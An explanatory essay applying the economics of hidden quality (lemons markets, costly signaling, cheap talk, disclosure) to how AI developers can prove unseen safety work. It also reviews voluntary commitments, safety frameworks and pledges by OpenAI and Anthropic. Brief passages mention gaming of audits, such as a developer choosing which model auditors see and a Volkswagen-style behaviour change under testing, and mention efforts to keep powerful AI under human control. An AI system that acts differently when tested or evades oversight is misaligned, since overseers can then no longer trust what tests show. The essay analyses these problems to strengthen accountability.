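# How AI developers can signal safety work that customers and investors cannot see

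## Why customers and investors cannot see most safety work

AI developers train large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them, either directly, as chatbots or coding assistants, or through other firms that build products on the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that many developers at the leading edge (the "frontier") invest substantially in safety, but the details remain largely hidden from users, investors, insurers and policymakers. Since about 1970, economists have studied markets in which buyers cannot easily judge quality, mostly those for used cars, medical treatment and repair work. Their tools help explain why a developer's safety work may go unrewarded, and why a developer that does this work would want a way to prove it.

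### What a user notices and what stays hidden

Users can see some safety features directly, such as a chatbot's refusal to write malicious software. They find out that a coding assistant is unreliable as soon as the program crashes. A privacy menu shows whether the company may train on a customer's conversations, although the customer has to trust the company that the setting works.

Much of the remaining work happens before release or inside the company. For example, Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers then fixed them. Customers who bought the finished product did not see the problems or the fixes. A developer that skipped such testing could ship a product that looks much the same in ordinary use.

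Hidden safety work is safety work that a user or investor cannot observe from the product. It includes alignment research (the attempt to make a model pursue what its makers intend), internal monitoring, and the containment of models under test. Some of it concerns models that customers will never use, because a developer may run a powerful system only for its own staff. Publication cannot reveal all of this work. Developers withhold some details of how a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, with good reason, because those details would help people trying to build one.

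### Search, experience and credence attributes

In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience attributes, which the buyer can judge only afterwards. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect, and wine, which the buyer has to taste. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence attributes, which the buyer cannot judge even after using the product, or can judge only at great expense. A driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing, because the car works afterwards either way.

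An AI product has attributes of all these kinds. The price of access is a search attribute, and accuracy on the customer's own work is mostly an experience attribute. Protection against a rare catastrophe is a credence attribute, because a customer learns little about it from use. In a hypothetical example, a careless developer, which does little hidden safety work, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a careful developer, which does a great deal, has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A customer who starts out thinking the two types equally likely should raise the probability that the developer is careful from 50 percent to only 50.1 percent after five years without a catastrophe. Reaching 95 percent from this evidence alone would take about 3,300 years without one.

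A catastrophe would be far more informative. On the same figures, it would make the odds ten to one that the developer was careless, but the customer would learn this only after the harm. Near misses and small incidents happen more often and give outsiders some evidence if someone reports them.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to a market when buyers cannot tell good quality from bad. Its main example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Good and bad cars sell at the same price because only the seller knows the difference. The reward for selling a good car goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises the average quality of the cars they sell.

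The argument also applies to AI developers. In a simple example, ten developers each sell one licence. A licence is worth 100 to a buyer if the developer is careful and 60 if it is careless. Supplying it costs a careful developer 85 and a careless one 50. Buyers know how many developers of each type there are but cannot tell which is which, so they pay the average value of a licence.

| Careful developers out of ten | Price | Profit of a careful developer | Profit of a careless developer |
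|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 15 | none in the market |
| 9 | 96 | 11 | 46 |
| 5 | 80 | −5 | 30 |
| 0 | 60 | none in the market | 10 |

With five developers of each type, the careful ones lose 5 on every licence. A careful developer that drops its safety work saves 35 per licence and lowers the market price by only 4, so it gains 31 whatever the others do. If every careful developer does this, all ten earn 10 per licence, although they would each earn 15 if all were careful. A developer that refuses to cut corners keeps losing money and eventually leaves the market, which also lowers average quality.

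The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own example, where no car sells at any price even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. That average is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p.

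Disclosure works rather well when buyers can verify quality and disclosing it costs nothing, because good sellers speak up and buyers draw their own conclusions about the silent ones. But buyers cannot verify hidden safety work. Brundage and colleagues see this as a risk in frontier AI, since responsible developers bear higher safety costs while less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply. Their paper uses this risk to argue for independent audits and does not measure the effect. A statement that costs almost nothing whether or not it is true is cheap talk, so a developer that wants to be believed must do something that a careless developer would not find profitable to imitate.

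The real market also differs from the table in several ways. AI products do not sell at one price, and customers choose largely on what a model can do. Some hidden safety work pays for itself by catching a fault before it becomes an expensive incident. Much of the cost of safety work also does not rise with each licence sold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes safety research as having fixed, upfront costs and considerable spillovers, so rivals benefit from it too. A careful developer may therefore make a profit on every sale and still fail to recover what it spent on research. A total collapse like the one in the car example seems unlikely. More plausibly, companies will go on selling very successfully while doing too little hidden safety work.

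*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how buyers behave under this kind of uncertainty. In its experiment, 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were low-quality "lemons". Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were common, and they improved only slightly with practice. An accuracy label helped them enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, even though a third of the lemons could also qualify for it.

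The result is encouraging about the value of partial information, but the task was much easier than judging safety. Participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct, which a customer worried about catastrophe never does. The experiment also held prices fixed and had no human sellers, so it tested the lemons argument's claim about buyers but not its claim that good suppliers withdraw.

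### Hidden type and hidden action

In the lemons problem, the seller's quality already exists but the buyer cannot see it, which leads to what economists call adverse selection. Moral hazard arises when the seller can change its behavior after the deal. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor* (2025) combines both in a simple model of AI agents that work for clients. The quality of the work depends on the agent's type (how capable it is) and its action (how much effort it makes after accepting the job). The client cannot observe the type, which causes adverse selection, or the action, which causes moral hazard.

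A developer's type is whether it is careful or careless when the customer signs, and its action is what it does afterwards. A bank might choose a developer with an excellent safety team, sign a three-year contract, and never learn that half the team moved to product work in the fourth month. The bank would have judged the developer's type correctly but not received the safety work it expected.

The two problems call for different evidence. An inspection before signing can help a customer choose a developer, but it gives no assurance about the developer's effort in the third year of the contract. For that, the customer needs either repeated checks or a developer that stands to lose something if its effort drops. The second problem is unusually severe in AI because developers keep changing their models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading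 within days or weeks.

### Why reputation does less than usual

Most markets with imperfectly informed buyers do not collapse, partly because sellers want repeat business. Akerlof listed brand names, guarantees and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, and noted that brand names let disappointed customers retaliate. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces the promise of quality, that buyers know which firm made the product, and that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying. Even then, a firm keeps its promise only if it earns a premium over its costs and the future premiums it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

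A simplified version of their condition shows what goes wrong with catastrophic risk. Let c be what a developer saves each year by dropping safety work that customers cannot see, m the yearly premium it earns while customers trust it, r the interest rate, and d the chance each year that customers discover the cheating. Future premiums are worth m/r today. Honesty is more profitable than cheating if d × m/r is greater than c, so m must be greater than c × r/d.

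With the saving of 35 from the table, an interest rate of 10 percent and certain discovery within a year, the required premium is 3.5. A careful developer could charge 88.5 for a licence worth 100 and have good reason to stay careful. If customers discover carelessness only through a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance, the required premium is 3,500, which no buyer will pay for a licence worth 100. If discovery is certain but takes ten years, the premium is about 56, which pushes the price well above what the licence is worth. Klein and Leffler noted that poorer communication among buyers raises the premium, and that no premium is enough if everyone knows in advance when the firm will make its last sale.

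The threat of losing customers is even weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer. The developer's actual customers have little reason to leave, because their own service works as well as before. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes from the economic literature that market forces help deter accidents that hurt a product's buyers but don't sufficiently deter catastrophes that hurt other people.

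Liability could fill the gap by making the developer pay victims, but only up to the value of what the developer owns. A company whose assets are less than the damage it might cause is "judgment-proof" for the excess, and the same limit applies to any guarantee it offers customers.

One firm's failures can also damage other firms' reputations. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot identify who made a product, poor quality reduces the whole industry's future sales, and each firm has less reason to maintain its own standard. Customers can usually name the developer of a chatbot, but a sufficiently bad accident might frighten them away from AI in general, including products from careful developers. Trout compares such an event to Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, and treats the shared damage as a collective action problem.

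### Who reads the signals

Consumers mostly want to know whether a product will hurt them or their families, give them bad advice or leak their data. They have little time to investigate and usually lack the expertise to interpret a technical report.

Business customers have more to lose and more staff who can ask questions. A hospital or bank that deploys a model wants to know whether the model will fail in use and whether buying it will look reasonable afterwards. The legal standard of care for deploying frontier AI is unsettled, so Brundage and colleagues expect adopters to value independent evidence that they took proper care before any harm occurred. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model also inherits flaws it may be unable to find. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models the incentives in such supply chains.

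Investors want to know whether an accident could bring lawsuits, drive away customers or make insurance unobtainable, and whether safety work will slow down revenue. They consider harm to others mainly when the company has to pay for it. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is at most $200 million a year. On financial grounds alone, they would want the developer to spend up to that amount each year to remove the risk, which is a tenth of the expected damage. An investor with holdings across the whole economy would bear more of the damage and might want the developer to spend more. There is less evidence than theory on whether customers and investors actually pay for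 safety at all.

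## When a costly signal separates careful developers from careless ones

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants. They cannot see how productive people will be before hiring them, and every applicant claims to be good at the job. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that employers can learn something from an applicant's education even if it doesn't make people more productive, provided that able people find education cheaper or easier to get than less able people do. Much the same condition applies when customers try to judge an AI developer by whether it admits inspectors, publishes research or delays a product.

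### Two developers and one signal

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Any given amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much in money, time and effort. The employer expects workers with at least a certain amount of education to be the more productive ones, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1. If that amount would cost a less productive worker between 1 and 2, it would cost a more productive worker less than 1. Since getting it raises pay by 1, only the more productive workers do so, and the employer's expectation turns out to be correct.

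Suppose any AI developer earns $100 million more if customers believe it is careful than if they believe it is careless. It can send a signal of size e, for example by opening its internal systems to inspection, with a larger e meaning a more thorough inspection. The signal costs a careful developer e million dollars and a careless one 2.5e million, because the careless developer must first create the records, monitoring and controls that the careful one already has. The table shows what each would gain from sending the signal if customers took it as proof of care.

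| Size of signal (e) | Gain to a careful developer | Gain to a careless developer | Who would send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 50 | both |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | careful only |
| 70 | 30 | −75 | careful only |
| 100 | 0 | −150 | careful only |
| 120 | −20 | −200 | neither |

The careful developer is willing to send the signal if e is at most 100. The careless one has nothing to gain once e reaches 40, because 2.5e is then 100. (At exactly 40 and exactly 100, one of them breaks even, and the table assumes that it does what customers expect.) Values of e from 40 to 100 therefore produce separation, in which the two types act differently and customers can tell them apart. When e is 20, both types would send the signal, which economists call pooling, and customers would soon have no reason to believe it.

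The signal can't separate the two developers if it costs both the same. At a size of 60, each would pay 60 to gain 100, so both would send it, while at 120 neither would. Any signal worth sending for the careful developer is also worth sending for the careless one. A developer that spends $60 million on something visible has therefore shown only that it has $60 million. Customers learn about its hidden safety work only if a careless developer would have had to spend more or would have gained less.

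Spence also noted that a difference in costs is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to separate the two types, because the available signals may be the wrong sizes. If the only inspections on offer had sizes of 30 and 120, the small one would be cheap enough for a careless developer to buy and the large one would be too expensive for a careful developer. A signal also fails if its other benefits make it worth the price even to a careless developer, because then everyone buys it and customers cannot use it to tell the types apart. Protection against hackers could fail this way, since developers also have reason to buy it to stop a thief from selling a stolen model to a rival.

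Spending more on the signal doesn't give customers more information. If a careful developer spends 70 instead of 40, customers learn exactly the same thing, and the developer has 30 less.

### When everyone sends the signal, or nobody does

Even when a signal costs careless developers more, the outcome depends on what customers expect. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and customers treat a developer they know nothing about as average, which is worth 50 to that developer. Suppose also that customers regard any developer without a signal of size 15 as careless. A careful developer will pay 15 to keep the 50, and a careless one will pay 37.5. Both types send the signal, so customers learn nothing from it. Spence described educational requirements of this kind, which persist because any one worker who ignored them would earn less.

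Careful developers may send no signal if customers demand too much. If only a signal of size 60 would convince customers, a careful developer would have 40 left after paying for it. It does better to stay silent and collect the 50 that customers will pay for an average developer. Nobody then finds out that the signal would have worked.

Separation can also leave everyone worse off. If 70 percent of developers are careful and nobody signals, every developer earns 70, whether careful or careless. With the cheapest signal that separates the two groups, careful developers earn 60 and careless ones earn nothing. Spence found that the same can happen in the job market, where the resources people spend on education may only sort them.

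The workers in Spence's example could not change how productive they were, but a developer can decide how much hidden safety work to do. This makes signaling more valuable here than in his example. Hidden safety work earns nothing extra in a lemons market. But when a signal of size 40 separates careful developers from careless ones, a developer that does the work and sends the signal gains 60, so the work is profitable if it costs less than 60.

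A second, less encouraging difference is that Spence's employers eventually discover how productive their workers are and revise their beliefs about education, while customers worried about catastrophic risk rarely get such feedback. These customers may wrongly treat a certificate as evidence of care for many years, or keep ignoring a signal that is informative.

### Penalties for false claims

A signal can cost an honest sender fairly little if it is likely to cost a dishonest one a lot later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces this idea to Spence's later work on "contingent contracts", in which what the seller finally receives depends on the quality the buyer eventually observes. A warranty, for example, costs makers of good washing machines little because they rarely have to honor it.

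Suppose a developer announces that it keeps all its models securely contained during testing. The announcement costs 5, mostly for lawyers and publicity. If someone exposes the claim as false, the developer pays a penalty P, which could be a fine, damages or lost business. A careless developer has a 30 percent chance of exposure. A careful one has a 5 percent chance, because auditors and journalists make mistakes and even careful companies have lapses.

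The careless developer keeps quiet if the expected cost of the claim is at least as large as the 100 it would gain:

5 + 0.30 × P ≥ 100, so P must be at least about 317.

The careful developer makes the claim if its own expected cost is no more than 100:

5 + 0.05 × P ≤ 100, so P must be no more than 1,900.

Any penalty between about 317 and 1,900 separates careful developers from careless ones. At the lower end, the careful developer's expected cost is about 21, roughly half what it paid for the cheapest separating signal in the first example. A penalty above 1,900 would also deter careful developers from making claims, so harsher penalties do not always make claims more informative.

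The penalty must be much larger when exposure is unlikely. If the chance of exposure falls to 4 percent for the careless developer and 1 percent for the careful one, deterring the careless developer takes a penalty of at least 95/0.04, or 2,375. A company that can pay only 1,000 is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so the larger penalty does not deter it. Its expected cost of making a false claim is 5 plus 4 percent of 1,000, or 45, and the claim brings in 100.

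With the penalty fixed at 1,000, the careless developer's chance of exposure would have to rise to at least 9.5 percent, while the careful developer's chance stayed below that. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage suggests raising the chance of exposure through a worldwide system that pays whistleblowers who report false claims about AI safety. He compares this to the bounties the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of financial fraud, and hopes the system would rarely have to pay out because developers would know they could not lie for long without being caught. He also warns that a badly designed scheme could encourage people to spread disinformation or to create the bad behavior they report. In the example, false reports would also raise the careful developer's chance of exposure and narrow the range of penalties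 that work.

A penalty that is large enough today may also be too small later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this problem for the United States, which might want to convince rival countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that the future penalty for breaking such a promise must exceed what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. If AI produces enormous economic growth, sums that seem very large now might seem trivial by then. The same reasoning applies to companies. With a 30 percent chance of exposure, a penalty of 1,000 gives a false claim an expected cost of 305, which is enough to deter a company when customers' trust is worth 100 but not once that trust is worth 400.

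Someone also has to want to punish the developer for breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Customers may be just as forgiving if abandoning a safety promise lets a developer give them a better product six months earlier.

### When cheap talk still informs

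Cheap talk is useless in the examples above because both developers will say that they are careful. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that economists treat such statements inconsistently, sometimes assuming that communication leads to efficient results and sometimes that talk is never credible. They think both assumptions are wrong.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 analysis shows that free, uncheckable messages can convey information when speaker and listener want roughly the same thing. Suppose a developer knows how much human checking its model needs in a hospital, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the hospital knows only that every level is equally likely. The hospital wants to do exactly as much checking as the model needs. The developer would prefer one point less, because heavy checking makes the product less attractive. Each side's loss grows with the square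 of the distance from the level it wants, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

The hospital can believe a rough statement from the developer but not an exact number, because the developer would always give one that was slightly too low. The developer says "light" if the need is below 7 and "heavy" if it is above 7. The hospital responds to "light" with 3.5, the middle of that range, and to "heavy" with 8.5. When the need is exactly 7, the developer would like a response of 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 7 it prefers "light" and above 7 it prefers "heavy", so it tells the truth in both cases.

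In this example, the hospital can distinguish at most two levels. If the developer wanted only half a point less than the hospital, three levels would be possible. If it wanted at least 2.5 points less, no statement would be informative. The developer's bias also makes its warnings more precise than its reassurances, since "heavy" covers 3 points of the scale and "light" covers 7.

AI developers and their customers both want to avoid faults that would drive customers away, so a developer's warning that its coding assistant sometimes deletes files is probably believable even without a costly signal to back it up. Interests diverge much further over risks to outsiders. A developer may gain a lot by playing down the chance that criminals will misuse its model, and its customers can't easily check whether it is right.

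A statement that anyone can make for free can also lose its meaning over time. MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, describes an example from gig platforms, where freelancers look for short contracts. For years the platforms let workers state how many hours a week they were available. The indicator worked at first, and workers who claimed high availability got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6 percent of workers had marked themselves as available for at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were. Those who claimed full-time availability then accepted invitations only slightly more often than those who did not.

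The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics lists longer communication, advice from additional experts and contracts with the expert as ways to get better information from a biased expert. A customer can hire its own adviser, or make the developer accept liability in the contract, so that it doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word.

### What customers can infer from silence

The idea that good sellers speak up when buyers can check their claims goes back to 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that such sellers will end up revealing almost everything they know.

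In a simple example, ten developers have scores from 1 to 10 on a test of how well they contain their models. Each developer knows its own score and may publish it or keep it private, but it cannot lie, because anyone can check a published result. Customers pay a developer according to its published score, or according to the average score of all the silent developers if it keeps its score private.

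If none of the ten developers publishes, each receives the average, 5.5. The developer with a score of 10 publishes because it can then get 10. The average of the remaining nine falls to 5, so the developer with a 9 publishes too. That lowers the average to 4.5, and the developer with an 8 follows. This continues until only the developer with a score of 1 has no reason to publish, and customers can work out its score anyway.

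The argument fails at the first step if customers cannot check the scores, as is usual with hidden safety work. A developer with a score of 2 can announce a 10, so a developer with a real 10 gains nothing by announcing it. Customers therefore cannot infer a developer's score from either its announcement or its silence.

The process also partly fails if publishing is expensive. Suppose publishing costs the equivalent of 2 points. Developers with scores from 6 to 10 still publish. The developer with a 5 would be left with 3 after the cost, which is the average score of the five remaining developers, so it gains nothing by publishing and the process stops. Customers treat all five silent developers as a 3, although their scores range from 1 to 5.

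For AI developers, the main drawback of publishing is probably the sensitive information it could reveal, rather than the expense. Brundage points out that evidence that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A very careful developer might be especially reluctant to publish it, and customers would be wrong to conclude from its silence that it was careless. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm certain claims without revealing all the evidence behind them. He also notes that if regulators made every company share the same information, no company would take a commercial risk by going first.

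Customers must also know what a developer could have published. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, observes that technology companies can mislead without saying anything false, by emphasizing a good result on one measure and leaving out poor results on related ones. If a developer runs twenty tests and publishes five, customers can draw conclusions about the other fifteen only if they know those tests were run. Otherwise, they will judge the developer by the five it chose.

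### Four kinds of cost

Quek sorts costly signals into four categories, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. His examples come from international relations, where governments try to convince each other that they will carry out a threat or keep a promise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these categories to AI in a 2023 report, with case studies that include Anthropic's delayed release of its model Claude.

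| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | later | yes, only if it breaks its word | a public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | now | no | a large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment | later | no | tools that keep account of how a data center uses its AI chips |
| Reducible | now | yes, it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

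CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender has paid whether or not it backs down. It also leaves out Spence's condition that the signal must cost a careless developer more than a careful one. Any kind of costly signal can fail that condition, so calling a signal costly does not establish that it is informative.

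Of the four, sunk costs are the weakest at separating careful developers from careless ones. A $60 million testing facility costs both types of developer the same amount, and an idle facility looks much like a busy one from outside. Tied hands work like the penalty example. A promise to test every model is little burden to an honest developer, but a dishonest one risks a serious penalty if someone is likely to find out and able to impose it.

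Installment costs help guard against a developer that stops making an effort after customers sign a contract, because customers can see each year whether it is still paying. The weakness is that the developer may stop paying. Quek notes that a sender who only promises future installments may also need to tie its hands, so that it has a reason to continue. For instance, a developer could agree to a cancellation fee in a three-year inspection contract.

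Reducible costs, which a developer can partly recover later, may be enough by themselves to separate careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a developer spends 120 on tools for understanding what happens inside its models. A careful developer uses them and saves 80 on later safety work, so its net cost is 40. A careless developer doesn't use them, so its net cost is the full 120, which is more than the 100 it could gain by looking careful. The example assumes the tools are useful only for safety. If they also help engineers improve the product, a careless developer recovers some of its money too.

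Quek also tested how people read these signals, in experiments with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened war against another over territory and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to follow through. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low, but sunk, installment and tied-hands costs did so only when they were high.

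These results suggest that people do pay attention to costs, but they are weak evidence about customers of AI developers, because the participants knew exactly what each signal cost and were judging threats of war. It makes sense to take an expensive threat seriously, since a country that does not care about the territory is unlikely to pay so much to bluff over it. But a careless developer may care just as much about sales as a careful one. If a large safety budget impresses customers in the same way, they may give credit for spending that either type of developer could afford.

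### Signals that are hard to fake

A signal can also separate the two types because careless developers are likely to fail when they try to send it. Rosenstock gives the example of gazelles, some of which jump high when they see a predator. The jump shows that they are agile and would be difficult to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot do it convincingly. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but some harmless frogs have them too.

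Rosenstock argues that cost and difficulty of faking both deter careless developers and can replace each other. Suppose a safety demonstration costs both types of developer the same amount, and convincing customers is worth 100. A careful developer always convinces them, while a careless one succeeds half the time. The careless developer's expected gain is 50 before costs, so a cost of 50 is enough to deter it. If it succeeded one time in ten, a cost of 10 would be enough, and if it never succeeded, the demonstration could be free.

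A signal that costs every developer the same can still be informative if careless developers gain less from it, which qualifies the earlier result about equal costs. MIT IDE found something similar among job applicants who could pay to boost their applications. Unqualified workers had less reason to pay because they would still have to compete with better candidates at the interview. An inspection could likewise give careless developers less reason to pay for a signal, provided that inspectors usually notice problems.

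Rosenstock also describes earlier work with Cailin O'Connor, which modeled people who meet repeatedly and can apologize after letting each other down. Cooperation survived dishonest apologies when apologizing was either costly enough or hard enough to fake. It also required that the same people kept meeting and that some were willing to accept an apology. An AI developer and a large business customer may well have this kind of relationship, but a developer and the potential victims of a catastrophe do not.

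A signal that is hard to fake won't necessarily stay that way. Once customers reward a particular test result, developers have a reason to find easier ways of producing it, and the result may no longer indicate the same level of care.

### Four questions about any signal

The models above give customers and investors a practical way to examine whatever a developer offers as evidence.

1. Can the receiver see it? A signal works only on people who observe it and understand roughly what it involved. CSET warns that even officials may misinterpret signals if they lack the context to judge them. A developer may give government testers very convincing evidence in private, and its customers will know only that a meeting took place. A published safety budget has a different problem, because customers can see the figure but usually not what it paid for.

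2. Does it cost a careless developer more? The extra cost can take the form of additional work, a greater risk of punishment or a lower chance of success. The simplest way to check is to imagine a developer that has done almost no hidden safety work and to ask what it would have to do to produce the same signal. If it could do so with a good writer and an afternoon, the signal is cheap talk. If it would first have to build most of the controls that it claims to have, customers have learned a good deal.

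3. Does it concern the hidden work itself? Spence pointed out that a characteristic may be informative for some jobs and not for others, because the people who find it easy to acquire may not be the ones who are good at the job in question. A demanding privacy certificate may identify developers that handle customer data well without revealing anything about how they contain dangerous models. Brundage worries that a developer might deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. He also mentions the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars reduced their emissions during official tests and polluted far more on the road. The test results were real, but drivers and regulators wanted to know about the road.

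4. Is it hard to withdraw? Signaling models usually assume that the sender's type never changes, and Patell and Guest show that a signal which would be credible on that assumption can fail without it. A developer may be careful in March and have new management and much less money in October. Inspectors whom it invited as a courtesy can lose their access the same week. Inspectors with a three-year contract and a right to publish their findings are much harder to remove, and an attempt to remove them would itself be informative.

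## Public commitments and what makes one binding

A public promise by an AI developer is binding only if breaking it brings a penalty that the developer cannot waive by itself. Few of the promises that AI developers have made since 2023 are binding in this sense.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming), to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can do.

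Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their word. The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

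The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent (four indicators).

A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Companies scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because a developer with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. Only the lower one fits its other results, since five companies scoring at most 66.7 percent cannot lift the average of sixteen above 21 percent.)

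Some of the points were also easy to earn. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising, and every company got a point for belonging to a government consortium. Many got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their safety teams, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. These results suggest that companies were most willing to keep the promises that required little of them, although the study can't show what they would have done without signing.

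The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments and set no penalty for ignoring them. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. They recommend that some time after making a commitment, for example six months, companies report what they have done about it and whether they changed anything as a result.

### What safety frameworks promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had done so and that six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

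The researchers, who work at the risk-management organization SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent.

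These scores look worse than they are because the researchers deliberately chose a standard from industries with decades of practice. The paper also discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The frameworks' wording is a bigger problem for customers than their scores. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A developer can hardly break a promise to keep risks acceptable if it decides for itself what is acceptable, and no company scores as much as 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance in terms an outsider could check.

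Some frameworks have also become weaker. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it had dropped this commitment and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. An earlier draft also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded these on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework in August omitted them. Google DeepMind had a threshold that gave doubled research progress as an example, but replaced it with one that mentions only substantial acceleration. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The old thresholds may have been badly chosen, but outsiders could not tell whether the changes improved the frameworks or weakened them.

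The evaluation covers only what companies wrote, not whether they did it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised in its framework. A careless developer could match Anthropic's score of 34 percent by copying its framework.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on keeping AI systems far more intelligent than people under human control. It promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to this work over four years. The pledge sounded precise, and it looked like a costly signal because computing power is expensive and product teams always want more of it.

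OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024, Fortune) reported that the team never received the promised share, according to unnamed people familiar with its work. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research.

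Even with full access to OpenAI's accounts, an auditor might have struggled to show that it had broken its pledge. The pledge covered 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If its capacity doubled every year, the pledged amount would be only 2.5 percent of the total three years later. OpenAI had also not said how much the team would get each year, so it could have claimed in 2024 that most of the computing power was still to come. And it had not said whether safety research by other teams would count.

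Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to see the figures or to demand the computing power. The company lost some respected researchers and received bad publicity, but it could end the arrangement without anyone else's consent. Customers learned about the problem because employees left and talked about it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing.

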